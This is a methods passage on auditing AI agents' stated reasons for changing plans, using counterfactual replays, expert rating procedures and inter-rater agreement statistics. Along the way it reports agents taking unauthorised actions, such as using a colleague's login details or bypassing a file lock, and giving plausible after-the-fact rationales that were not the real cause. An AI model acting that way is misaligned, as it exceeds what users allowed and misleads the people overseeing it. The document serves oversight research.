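Restoring the state is easiest in a simulation. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a simulated back office in which software re-executes every recorded action and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte. The paper tests whether another model can rescue a failed run by replacing one action. Testing whether a stated reason is true is a different task, but it needs the same restoration. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that can replace an observation and run the agent forward many times, but the method excludes real tools with side effects, and Shah has validated it only on synthetic cases. The payment test can avoid most side effects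 by stopping as soon as the agent states its next plan, before it renews anything.

Step 3 matters because the agent may not repeat its original decision even when nothing has changed. Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness. Canale and Soulis compared every proposed fix with five re-runs of the agent's original action, and discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because their outcomes varied too much when restarted. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from an agent's search results and attributing every later difference to the deletion. That inference is safe only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly, or if the comparison averages over enough runs.

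The comparison should also be made close to the decision. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs. By the end of a long task, a difference in the outcome may have little to do with the trigger.

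The result also depends on what replaces the trigger. An empty error log might be unusual enough to prompt a different change of plan. For some purposes, a warning that the certificate expires next month would be a better substitute, because it tests whether the agent responds to the fact that the certificate has expired or to any mention of a certificate.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to prompts, with 30 responses per version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. They also gave another model three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the results of such edits. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript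 alone, so they cannot yet replace testing the edits directly.

### The test on the payment run

In a hypothetical test, the tester restores the payment run to the point where the agent reads the error log. The agent drops the database hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs with the certificate error present and in 15 of 20 without it.

The effect is 90% − 75% = 15 percentage points. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about −9 to +38 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues count a shift of 15 points or less as no effect when they label their own edits. Reliably detecting a true 15-point difference would take about 100 runs per version.

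The test shows that the agent usually drops the database hypothesis even without the certificate error. It therefore doesn't confirm that the error made the agent drop the hypothesis, although it doesn't rule out a modest effect. A record that gave the error as the only reason would be misleading.

The complete record also cites the normal query times at step 4 as evidence against the old plan. If either finding alone is enough to make the agent change its plan, removing just one will have little effect. The tester can check this by removing each finding separately and then both together. Removing the query times also means removing the thought at step 5, which depends on them. The table extends the invented example.

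| What the agent saw | Dropped the database hypothesis | Chose to renew the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate error and normal query times | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Normal query times only | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Certificate error only | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Neither | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Removing both findings reduces the rate of dropping the hypothesis from 90% to 20%. Shah divides credit between interacting steps with the Shapley value, which averages what each step adds over every order of adding them. The same method works for triggers. The certificate error adds 15 percentage points when the query times are present and 60 when they are absent, an average of 37.5. The query times add 10 points when the certificate error is present and 55 when it is absent, an average of 32.5. The two averages add up to the full 70-point difference.

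The last column shows that the agent chose to renew the certificate in 17 of 20 runs with both findings, but in only one of 20 when the tester removed the error. The error therefore strongly affected which plan the agent adopted, even though the agent would probably have abandoned the old plan anyway. These counts also make it unlikely that the agent was renewing the certificate as a routine checklist item.

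A tester who counted only "changes of plan" would have missed this distinction. But even a large effect shows only what the agent tends to do from a given state, so it is strong evidence about the original run but can't prove what happened in it.

### Swapping scores and removing skills

When an agent chooses between options it has tried before, the stated trigger is often a score, such as "patch A passed the most tests". *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use such scores. Suppose a log records 0.9 for action A and 0.1 for action B. The researchers swap the scores in one version and, in another, move each action with its score to a different position in the log. An agent that follows the scores should change its choice after the swap but not after the move, while an agent that picks the first entry may do the opposite.

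They ran each version twice and corrected for random variation:

corrected effect = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions

Across 48 sets of histories, the corrected effect for GPT-6 Astra was 81 percentage points after the swap and zero after the move. In 24 bug-fixing tasks, the swap changed the agent's first choice of patch in 60% of comparisons and its final choice in 17%. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875. Moving complete entries changed no final choice.

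These results would support a stated trigger such as "patch A scored best", because they show that the agent relies on which score belongs to which action. But Xu and colleagues did not compare the effects with the agent's stated reasons. They also designed the main set of histories so that different decision rules would give different answers, which may not be true of real logs.

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* uses a coarser test, comparing runs with and without an added skill. It found 522 behavioural effects, but the average pass rate moved by only 0.3 points. One reason is that 37 of the 49 tasks already had pass rates of at least 90% without the skill, which left little room for improvement. Those 37 tasks accounted for 415 of the effects.

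Each version was run only once, so some of the 522 effects may be differences that would have appeared between two runs of the same version. For this reason, the researchers call their comparison descriptive, not causal. Running each task twice without the skill and applying the same rules would show how many "effects" arise by chance.

Some labels are stronger evidence than others that the skill caused the change. "Surface anchoring" requires that the agent copy a string from the skill into code where it doesn't fit, and that the string be absent from the other run, which is hard to explain without the skill. "Redundant exploration", extra work that leads to the same result, could easily happen without the skill. The rules also miss some harm. In the only task where the pass rate fell, the agent stopped too early, and no label for harm applied.

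### When wrong runs look well supported

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes a case in which a real observation did not justify the change that followed it. A model had to calculate the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. One option combined two correct answers, the number 98,770 and an equivalent formula, and the model initially gave that option a probability of 0.99. It then ran a Python program, which confirmed that both answers were correct, but switched to the option with only the number, saying that a single value was more direct. An auditor who checked only whether the program had returned 98,770 would have found nothing wrong.

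One audit covered 13,390 runs with tools, of which 5,725 ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5 labelled how the evidence in each run appeared to relate to the final answer.

| Apparent relation of evidence to the wrong answer | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | 2,098 | 36.6% |
| Contradicts it | 1,964 | 34.3% |
| Irrelevant | 1,550 | 27.1% |
| Other | 113 | 2.0% |

More than a third of the wrong runs therefore looked well supported. The share of well-supported runs that are wrong can't be calculated without the same figures for the 7,665 correct runs. The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 100 wrong runs, GPT-5 matched the majority of human annotators on 72%, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51, compared with 0.83 among the annotators themselves.

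In a separate check of 240 wrong runs, raters looked for the source of each error. In 34.6%, the model had accepted tool results that contradicted its answer, and in 15.0% it had misinterpreted correct results. Agreement between raters was only 0.485. The paper describes the raters both as three experts and as "same-model rounds", so it is unclear how independent their judgements were.

The researchers also tested what made models give up correct answers. In cases where a model was right and confident, they added the same misleading clue in different ways. When they presented the clue as a tool's output, the models switched to a wrong answer in 49.8% of cases on average. When they added a warning that tools can be wrong, the rate fell to 19.1%. A trail that cited only the clue as the trigger would leave out how the clue was presented, which strongly affected the decision.

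### Whether an unfaithful reason is still useful

Arguably, the real cause of an agent's change doesn't always matter. If the certificate had expired and could explain the failures, renewing it was reasonable, whatever led the agent to do so. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' rationales can be plausible after-the-fact justifications, but a reviewer can still check these against the evidence available when the agent acted.

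This is a good argument when the reviewer only has to decide whether to accept one change, because the reviewer can examine the certificate and the failures directly, and re-running the agent would add little. It is also a reason not to discard a record just because its causal claim has failed a test.

The real cause matters more when someone wants to predict what the agent will do next. An agent that renews certificates because renewal is on a checklist will be right when a certificate has expired and waste time when it hasn't. A reviewer relying on the agent's stated reason would approve the needed renewal but wouldn't expect the unnecessary ones. The operator also needs to know the real cause to correct the agent, since a better description of certificate errors won't help if the agent is ignoring them.

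A long trace usually contains many true facts, so an agent that picks the most acceptable one as its reason after making a change will often pass review. The reviewer should therefore look for evidence against the change as well as check the evidence the agent cites.

An operator can treat every trigger as a stated justification until someone has tested whether it caused the change. Re-running every record is too expensive, but the operator can re-run a random sample and the changes with serious consequences. Reviewers can rate the justification without knowing the result if the rating form has separate questions about justification and cause.

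## Asking experts to rate the trails

Whether a change of plan was sensible is a judgement for people who know the subject, and two such people may disagree. An auditor therefore asks several experts to rate the same records and compares their answers. The order of the work matters:

1. Choose the unit to rate, which here is one strategy change.
2. Write the questions and describe what each answer means.
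3. Select the records and the raters.
4. Run a pilot on records outside the main sample.
5. Have the raters work independently and save their answers.
6. Only then let them discuss their disagreements and settle on a final rating, the adjudicated label.

### One strategy change at a time

When raters are given a whole run, each has to decide which part of it to judge. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read failed agent runs and picked the step responsible for each failure. In 310 pairs of ratings, the two students picked the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. If the students had then rated whether the agent's decision was reasonable, many pairs would have judged different decisions.

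Marking the strategy change in advance is better. *VCE-Skill* (2026), which checks how well a language model classifies changes to agents' skills, highlights one unit per item and has annotators ignore errors elsewhere. The annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* used a spreadsheet with one row per action or claim and columns for the verdict and notes. Raters of a trail still need the full trace, since a detail such as the restart at step 10 of the payment run may affect their answer. But they can't report strategy changes missing from the trail, so someone else has to look for those.

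The choice of unit also affects how much the experts appear to agree. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts scored how well agents predicted the results of experiments. Their scores correlated at 0.940 when averaged for each model, but only 0.651 on single traces, because averaging cancels out many individual differences. An auditor who must accept or reject one decision needs the figure for single traces.

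### Three questions with described answers

Experts can read the question "Is this trail auditable?" in several ways, so they may agree on every fact about a trail and still rate it differently. For example, three experts might see the complete record from the payment run. The first answers yes because every field is filled in and the pointers work. The second answers no because the agent never ruled out an outage at the payment provider. The third answers no because renewing the certificate seemed premature.

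Three narrower questions avoid this problem. The table gives anchors, which are descriptions of what each answer means.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger in evidence before the change? | Every cited observation appears in the trace before the new plan | Only some of them do | None of them does |
| Did the trigger warrant the change? | A competent specialist who knew only what the agent knew could reasonably have made the same change | It justified further checks, but not yet the new plan | It had no bearing on the new plan or counted against it |
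| Is the recorded outcome correct? | The values match the trace, and the agent did skip any check marked "not checked" | The values match, but the record leaves out a result that qualifies them | The trace contradicts the record |

Each question also needs a "can't tell" answer for cases where part of the trace is missing, and the rubric has to explain how this differs from "no". In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled 32 runs by agents that work on software through its graphical interface, and many of their disagreements were about whether something was "not observed" or "unknown". The answer to the first question is "no" if the payment trace is complete and contains no certificate error, but "can't tell" if the error log is missing. A trigger such as "The logs looked suspicious" should get a "no" even if the trace is complete, because it doesn't identify any observation.

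For the complete payment record, the answer to the first question is "yes" because steps 4 and 7 both come before the new plan at step 8. The answer to the third is also "yes" because step 12 shows 0.3% and the agent did not look for further certificate errors. An expert might mark the outcome down because of the restart, so the rubric should state that this question is about whether the outcome is recorded correctly, not what caused it.

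The second question is harder, because most payments were still going through. One expert might answer "yes" because an expired certificate needs renewing in any case. Another might answer "partly" because the agent should first have found out why most payments still worked. With separate questions, the auditor can at least see that the experts disagree only on this point.

Raters should answer the first two questions before they see what happened next, so that hindsight doesn't affect their answers. They should also cite the steps that support each answer, as *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) requires of people who label failed runs. The citations help an adjudicator see whether two raters used different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently.

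### Choosing which decisions to rate

A random sample may contain too few faulty records. If 5% of records have a false outcome, a sample of 40 will contain about two, and an expert who approves everything will be right about 38 times. The sample needs enough faulty records for each question, since records with false outcomes can't show whether experts recognise an unwarranted change.

Lim and Neo (2026) used continuation audits in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. A continuation audit cuts a real coding session partway through and has one model play the user while another, the agent under test, continues the work. An automated judge then decides whether the agent did something the user had not authorised. Some of these actions were rare. For example, agents used a colleague's login details in only 1% to 6% of audits, so a random sample of ten audits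 would probably contain no examples.

To check the judge against a person, Lim and Neo chose ten audits for each of three behaviours: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had not, and three borderline cases. They weighted the results to match the proportions in the full set. Auditors of trails can sample the same way, or plant errors as in the earlier comparison of formats. Either way, the share of faulty records in the sample is not an estimate of the share in normal use.

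Expert time is scarce, so the sample should also favour decisions with serious consequences. Auditors could adapt the definitions in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A decision is "must-disclose" if it breaks an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task, risks substantial rework, or would probably have led the user to choose differently. It is "worth-disclose" if it carries less risk and is easier to reverse but still affects things like cost or quality.

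To find such decisions, they took 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done, and traced each objection back to the decision behind it. For each decision, they recorded the smallest set of evidence that supported the description, which was always one or two passages or tool results. They did not count the user's objection as evidence, because it came after the decision.

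Two reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions. In two related datasets, where the task was to match omitted requirements or altered program behaviour to the code, reviewers agreed on 92.4% and 93.6% of items. None of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement. All 100 sessions were included because they contained a consequential decision, so the 93% doesn't measure whether reviewers can tell consequential decisions from trivial ones. The paper's main text calls the figures "final agreement", but its appendix describes a second reviewer who worked without seeing the first's labels.

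Models are not yet reliable enough to choose the decisions alone, although automating this step would save time. A language model drafted the labels for these sessions, and human reviewers changed the rating of how critical the decision was in 25 of the 100 sessions and the supporting evidence in 36. Sun and colleagues also asked eight models to find the decisions themselves. The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the original trace, and in 37% to 61% when they read a version organised by activity.

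User objections are an imperfect guide too, because users can't object to decisions they never noticed. A reasonable sample would combine decisions flagged by users or models with others drawn at random, with the two groups reported separately.

Where possible, raters should not know which system produced a record. For *Insights Generator* (2026), 12 experts rated 23 findings that two systems had produced about agent traces. They saw one finding at a time, in the same layout and without the system's name. Researchers can likewise put trails from different agents into a common layout. If they can't hide the format, they can still hide the agent's name.

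### Raters, pilot and independent ratings

Any careful reader who understands traces can answer the questions about the trigger's presence and the recorded outcome, but judging whether the trigger warranted the change requires someone who knows payment systems. The raters should not include anyone who built the agent or wrote the trail. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) had one group of experts build the test set and a different group evaluate the method.

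Each record needs at least two raters, and it helps to vary the pairs. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) varied the pairs of experts who rated test scenarios for agents that diagnose industrial machinery, so that no single pair rated the whole sample.

A pilot can reveal a rater's misunderstanding of the task before it affects the results. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators read a coding run of 56 actions and marked where someone should have interrupted the agent. One flagged 53 actions as needing clarification, apparently because that annotator was labelling the type of each step. Modgil discarded those labels and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions. In *VCE-Skill*, annotators first practised on 20 extra items for each type of decision.

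Raters can discuss the pilot freely, because its purpose is to improve the rubric. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases from one dataset before they discussed what the categories meant. After the discussion, their agreement on this type of label was 88.2% overall. Raters who reuse the rubric without similar training should expect less agreement than this.

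In the main round, raters should work alone. Luo and colleagues asked experts to judge whether agents had behaved safely, and barred them from discussing cases, changing submitted answers, or using search engines or language models.

Starting from a shared draft also makes ratings less independent. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for failed coding runs, and two annotators then checked the evidence and finalised every label. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was between 0.78 and 0.94, but any mistake in the draft that both annotators missed counted as agreement. Labelling the full collection of more than 63,000 steps without help would have taken a great deal of work. *LongRCA Bench* used a better compromise, in which a model summarised the agent's activity to help annotators navigate it but did not suggest which step was at fault.

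### Why agreement comes from the first ratings

Agreement measured after raters discuss their answers can't show whether the rubric leads different people to the same answer. Two raters who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree about half the time. If they then discussed every difference until they agreed, their agreement would be 100%.

The annotators in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* had a kappa of 0.83 before discussion and 1.0 afterwards, but only the first figure measures reliability. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports unanimous agreement on which agent and step caused each failure, but its three annotators finalised a label only once all of them accepted it, so unanimity was guaranteed. Discussion may well have made these labels more accurate, though that is a separate matter from reliability.

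Dropping difficult cases inflates agreement in a similar way. For one part of *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the decisive error in each of 110 coding runs. The researchers kept only the 86 runs in which at least two annotators chose the same step, and calculated agreement on those. Filtering like this is a sensible way to build a test set with clear answers, but it excludes the 24 runs on which the annotators disagreed most.

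*CUA-SWE* handles this better. It reports the level of agreement between reviewers across all 32 runs before adjudication. The reviewers then examined 110 fields on which they differed and changed 17 of the main labels. Agreement on the stages of the agent's work was weak, so the paper presents those labels only as exploratory.

### How well experts have agreed

None of these studies asked experts to rate records of strategy changes, but several involved related judgements. The table shows raters' agreement before discussion, measured with kappa or with Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two raters. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

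| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Quality of written safety assessments | Alpha 0.86 |
| *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* | Single actions and claims in research runs | Kappa 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues | Quality of test scenarios | Alpha 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Modgil | When to interrupt a coding agent | Alpha 0.05 |

The 0.86 measures how closely experts agreed on the quality of written explanations, not on agents' behaviour. Six experts rated 400 texts in which a language model explained whether an agent had behaved safely, scoring each from 1 to 5 for logical structure, soundness and completeness. (The paper also gives the number of experts as five, but its total of 2,400 sets of ratings fits six.) Half the texts came from models using the new method, and these scored significantly higher on average. This clear difference may have made it easier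 to score consistently than it would be with records of similar quality.

In Modgil's study, the three annotators flagged eight, six and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The highest kappa between any two annotators was 0.35. These figures come from a single run, so the exact values mean little, but they show that trained people using the same written rubric can disagree widely.

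These studies used different raters, scales and material, so the questions alone can't explain the differences between them. Still, the research annotators checked small units against specified evidence, while Modgil's had to decide when an agent's difficulties justified stepping in. People rating trails will probably show a similar gap, agreeing more on whether the trigger and outcome are in the trace than on whether the change was warranted.

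### Settling disagreements

Li and colleagues describe a procedure that works for most disputes. Two experts rated each of 30 scenarios from 1 to 4 on realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer. If their ratings differed by two or more points on any of these, each expert first reread the scenario, seeing the other's score but not discussing it. If they still disagreed, they discussed the scenario with a third member of the team. The team then revised the scenario and had it rated again, or rejected it. Seven scenarios went through this process. The team accepted six after revision and replaced the seventh with a new one.

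The first step can catch slips with little effort, but seeing a colleague's score may also persuade an expert to give in, so the study should keep the original ratings. The last step needs to change for an audit. Li and colleagues could revise a scenario because they were building a test, but an auditor can't keep rewriting a trail to win the experts' approval. The auditor can clarify the rubric or find more evidence, and must mark the record as unresolved if neither settles the disagreement.

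The right remedy depends on why the experts disagreed.

| Cause | Example from the payment run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater overlooks the certificate error at step 7 | Show the rater the step and correct the label |
| Unclear rubric | Raters differ on whether the restart affects the third question | Rewrite the rubric and have raters answer again independently |
| Missing evidence | The error log is no longer available | Look for another copy, or keep "can't tell" |
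| Professional judgement | Experts differ on whether to renew the certificate before finding out why most payments worked | Record both answers and their reasons |

It can be hard to tell whether an annotator was careless or the rubric was unclear. One of Lim and Neo's rubrics covered sessions in which the user only asked questions, and the judge had to decide whether the agent edited, created or deleted files while answering. Their single human annotator disagreed with the judge on three of ten cases, for a kappa of 0.44. In all three, the agent had changed only comments, documentation or similar text, which the annotator considered too minor to count. Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread the rubric, which makes no exception for such edits.

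Their reading of the rubric is correct, but the annotator made the same assumption three times, which suggests that the rubric should have mentioned minor edits. The ruling also mattered a good deal, because by the annotator's answers only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts would have been right. It would have been more convincing if a third person had decided without knowing which answer was the judge's, but Lim and Neo do not report asking anyone to do this. Because there was only one annotator, the study also can't show whether two people would have agreed.

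Overlapping categories are another sign of an unclear rubric. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe agent runs. Their labels matched the final ones about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the type of harm, but only 67.3% of the time for the way the agent had failed, where the categories were closer in meaning. Training the raters more might help, but merging categories or adding a rule for choosing between them would address the overlap itself.

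In two of Lim and Neo's cases, the transcript did not show whether the agent had bypassed a file lock. The annotator chose "can't tell", and Lim and Neo left both cases out of the agreement figures. An audit should also report the number of such cases, since a trail that often leaves experts unable to answer is a poor one.

Some disagreements remain even when both experts have the same evidence and read the question the same way. Li and colleagues attribute some of the differences over realism to their experts' backgrounds in aerospace or rotating machinery. Pressing such experts to agree would hide useful information. If the operator needs a single label, it should choose a standard in advance and apply it to every record.

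Luo and colleagues flagged ambiguous safety cases and labelled them twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Judging without their method, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched 68.0% of the labels in the strict version of the dataset and 82.6% in the lenient version, so the choice of standard can greatly change how good a judge appears. In the payment run, a strict standard might require the agent to rule out other explanations before it changes a live system, and the renewal would then be only partly warranted. A lenient standard might accept any plausible, low-risk repair, and the renewal would then be warranted.

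## Measuring how far the experts agree

Researchers measure inter-rater reliability using the answers that experts save before discussing them. The simplest measure is the share of records on which two experts gave the same answer. That share can be high just because both experts say "yes" to almost everything, so researchers usually add a statistic that adjusts for this. Different statistics of this kind can give very different values for the same answers.

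### Two experts and 100 strategy changes

In an invented example, two experts review 100 strategy changes and judge whether the trigger warranted each one. They can answer only "yes" or "no", which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Second expert: yes | Second expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: yes | 85 | 5 |
| First expert: no | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is the share of matching answers, (85 + 5) / 100 = 0.90.

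Cohen's kappa compares the experts' observed agreement with the agreement expected if they had answered independently, each with the same share of "yes" answers. Each expert said "yes" to 90 of the 100 changes. Independent answers would both be "yes" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both "no" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 0.82.

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

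Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead. The experts gave 200 answers, 180 "yes" and 20 "no". Two answers drawn at random from this pool would differ 18.1% of the time.

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − 0.100 / 0.181 = 0.45

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some records, and that when they guess, they are equally likely to choose "yes" or "no". The closer the answers are to an even split, the more guessing it assumes. If π is the average share of "yes" answers, the correction for chance is γ = 2π(1 − π), which here is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

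AC1 = (observed agreement − γ) / (1 − γ) = (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88

Now suppose the experts had both said "yes" to 45 changes and both said "no" to 45, with the same ten disagreements.

| Statistic | 85 joint yes, 5 joint no | 45 joint yes, 45 joint no |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
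| When one expert says "no", how often the other does too | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but the agreement expected from independent answers falls from 0.82 to 0.50 when the answers are balanced. The experts' agreement then exceeds chance by 0.40 out of a possible 0.50, up from 0.08 out of a possible 0.18. AC1 falls because γ, its estimate of chance agreement, rises from 0.18 to 0.50.

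### Whether the low kappa is an artefact or a warning

High raw agreement with a low kappa is known as the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats it as a defect of kappa, which it warns may lead to biased conclusions when one of two answers makes up more than 60% of the results. It recommends AC1 in such cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* also favours AC1. In that study, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1.000 and their AC1 values from 0.757 to 1.000, which is closer to the raw percentages. That closeness is a doubtful advantage, because both statistics are meant to correct the raw percentage for chance agreement.

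A better argument for calling the low kappa an artefact is that kappa can fall even when the experts are just as skilled. Suppose each expert judges 95% of records correctly, whether the record is sound or faulty, and the two make their mistakes independently. If half the records are faulty, their answers will almost exactly match the balanced table above, with a kappa of about 0.80. If only 5% are faulty, their answers will almost exactly match the skewed table, with a kappa of about 0.45. An auditor therefore can't compare kappas from samples with different shares of faulty records, or assume that a kappa from a sample enriched with faulty records will hold in normal use.

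But the low kappa also reflects a real problem. When 5% of records are faulty, each expert correctly rejects about five faulty records and wrongly rejects about five sound ones, so an operator who acted on a single expert's rejection would be wrong about half the time.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1 for this kind of reason. They point out that γ is the probability that two independent raters with the same share of "yes" answers would disagree. AC1 therefore subtracts an expected disagreement from an observed agreement, which they find counterintuitive. In an extreme case they work out, two experts each reject ten of 100 records but never the same one. The experts agree on 80 records, the lowest number possible with those totals, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

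*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that the dispute is hard to settle with data because chance agreement can't be observed directly. It has to be calculated from an assumption about how raters would answer if they had nothing in common. The paper cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less than kappa from sample to sample, which is useful when samples are small and answers are skewed. It also cites Vach and Gerke's point that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated.

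The same pattern appears in real ratings. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to a question about completeness in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply that two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time, but when one said "yes", the other agreed only about 48% of the time.

In an audit, the rare answer is usually the important one because it identifies the faulty record. A low kappa is therefore better treated as a warning until someone has checked the rare answers. The simplest way to check them is to publish the counts for the four possible pairs of expert answers, or at least the rate of agreement on "no".

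### Repeated verdicts in the Stability Trap study

In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four language models judged 320 texts that models had written for two simulated personnel tasks, a performance review and a career statement. Each judge answered the same yes-or-no questions about each text 90 times, at temperature 0. One question was whether a headline began with an active verb. Agreement on it was 99.80% and AC1 was 0.996, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, was only 0.523. Shergadwala concludes, as others have, that low kappas in this kind of audit are statistical artefacts and not evidence of disagreement.

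The high agreement is between repeated runs of the same judge, so it does not measure whether two judges, or a judge and an expert, would agree. The low kappa may matter more than Shergadwala allows. In a single set of verdicts this skewed, a kappa of 0.523 would mean that when one run gave the rare verdict, another run repeated it only about half the time. This is a rough guide, because the published value averages 16 combinations of judge and writing model.

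The average also depends on how undefined kappas are handled. When every run gives the same verdict, observed and expected agreement are both 1 and kappa becomes 0/0. Shergadwala entered 1.0 in these cases. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) instead reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed on 14 of 14 models. With complete agreement, kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one score and undefined if they used only one, so it can't be zero. Researchers should report the 0/0 cases as undefined and give the raw counts.

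### HealthCraft's adjusted kappa

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tests agents on simulated emergency-medicine tasks. A language model judges whether each run met criteria such as ordering a particular treatment. Dent rewrote 44 of these criteria as fixed rules that check the log of tool calls, then compared the rules with the judge on 264 verdicts. The two agreed on 76.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.402.

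The judge had passed 79.5% of the criteria, so Dent also reported a prevalence-and-bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For yes-or-no answers, this sets expected agreement at one half:

PABAK = (observed agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × 0.7614 − 1 = 0.523

PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it has the same value, 0.80, for both tables in the invented example. It can also be lower than kappa. For tasks that tested clinical communication, raw agreement was 58.3%, PABAK was 0.167 and kappa was 0.211.

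Dent's analysis of the 63 disagreements is more useful than either statistic. In 46 of them, the judge passed a criterion although the log contained no successful tool call that met it. These false passes make up about 22% of all the criteria the judge passed. Dent presents the low kappa as an example of the paradox, and argues that even perfect rules could not reach 0.80 against a judge with so many false passes. That argument is correct, but it means the low kappa was evidence of a problem with the judge. The diagnosis is provisional because a program assigned the causes and physicians had not yet confirmed them.

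Dent also tried to make the verdicts less skewed by adding ten tasks in which the right decision was to hold back, such as not ordering a head scan for a low-risk patient. Dent expected agents to meet about 65% of the new criteria, but they met 92.9%. Designing harder cases may therefore not produce enough failures for a balanced sample, and planting known errors in finished records is more dependable.

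### Ordered answers, more raters and numerical scores

The rubric for rating trails allows "yes", "partly" and "no", and a study may have more than two experts. The table shows which data each statistic suits.

| Statistic | Number of raters | Type of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two or more | Any categories |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories without an order |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories |
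| Fleiss' kappa | Usually three or more, with the same number for every record | Categories without an order |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Unordered, ordered or numerical |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories without an order (a related statistic, AC2, handles ordered ones) |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters choose nearby levels. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between "yes" and "no" counts four times as much as one between "yes" and "partly". In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models*, raters scored how easily people could obtain and run each model. When they disagreed, their scores were always one level apart, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted kappa. Partial credit is reasonable if a one-level difference has little effect, but not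 if the operator accepts every "yes" and investigates every "partly". In that case, the auditor should also calculate how often raters agree on whether to accept or investigate, corrected for chance.

Measured agreement can depend a good deal on whether near misses get partial credit. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people scored 43 chatbot answers about university exam rules from 0 to 2 for correctness, and they often split between 1 and 2. The version of alpha for ordered ratings was 0.687, while Fleiss' kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, was 0.519.

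For numerical scores, such as a rating out of 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variation between items / (variation between items + error variation)

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of how far six people can bend their lower spine. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / 22.4 = 0.43. If the true values had four times the variance, with the same errors, reliability would be 38.4 / 51.2 = 0.75. A sample of very similar trails can therefore produce a low ICC even if the experts make only small errors, much as a skewed sample produces a low kappa.

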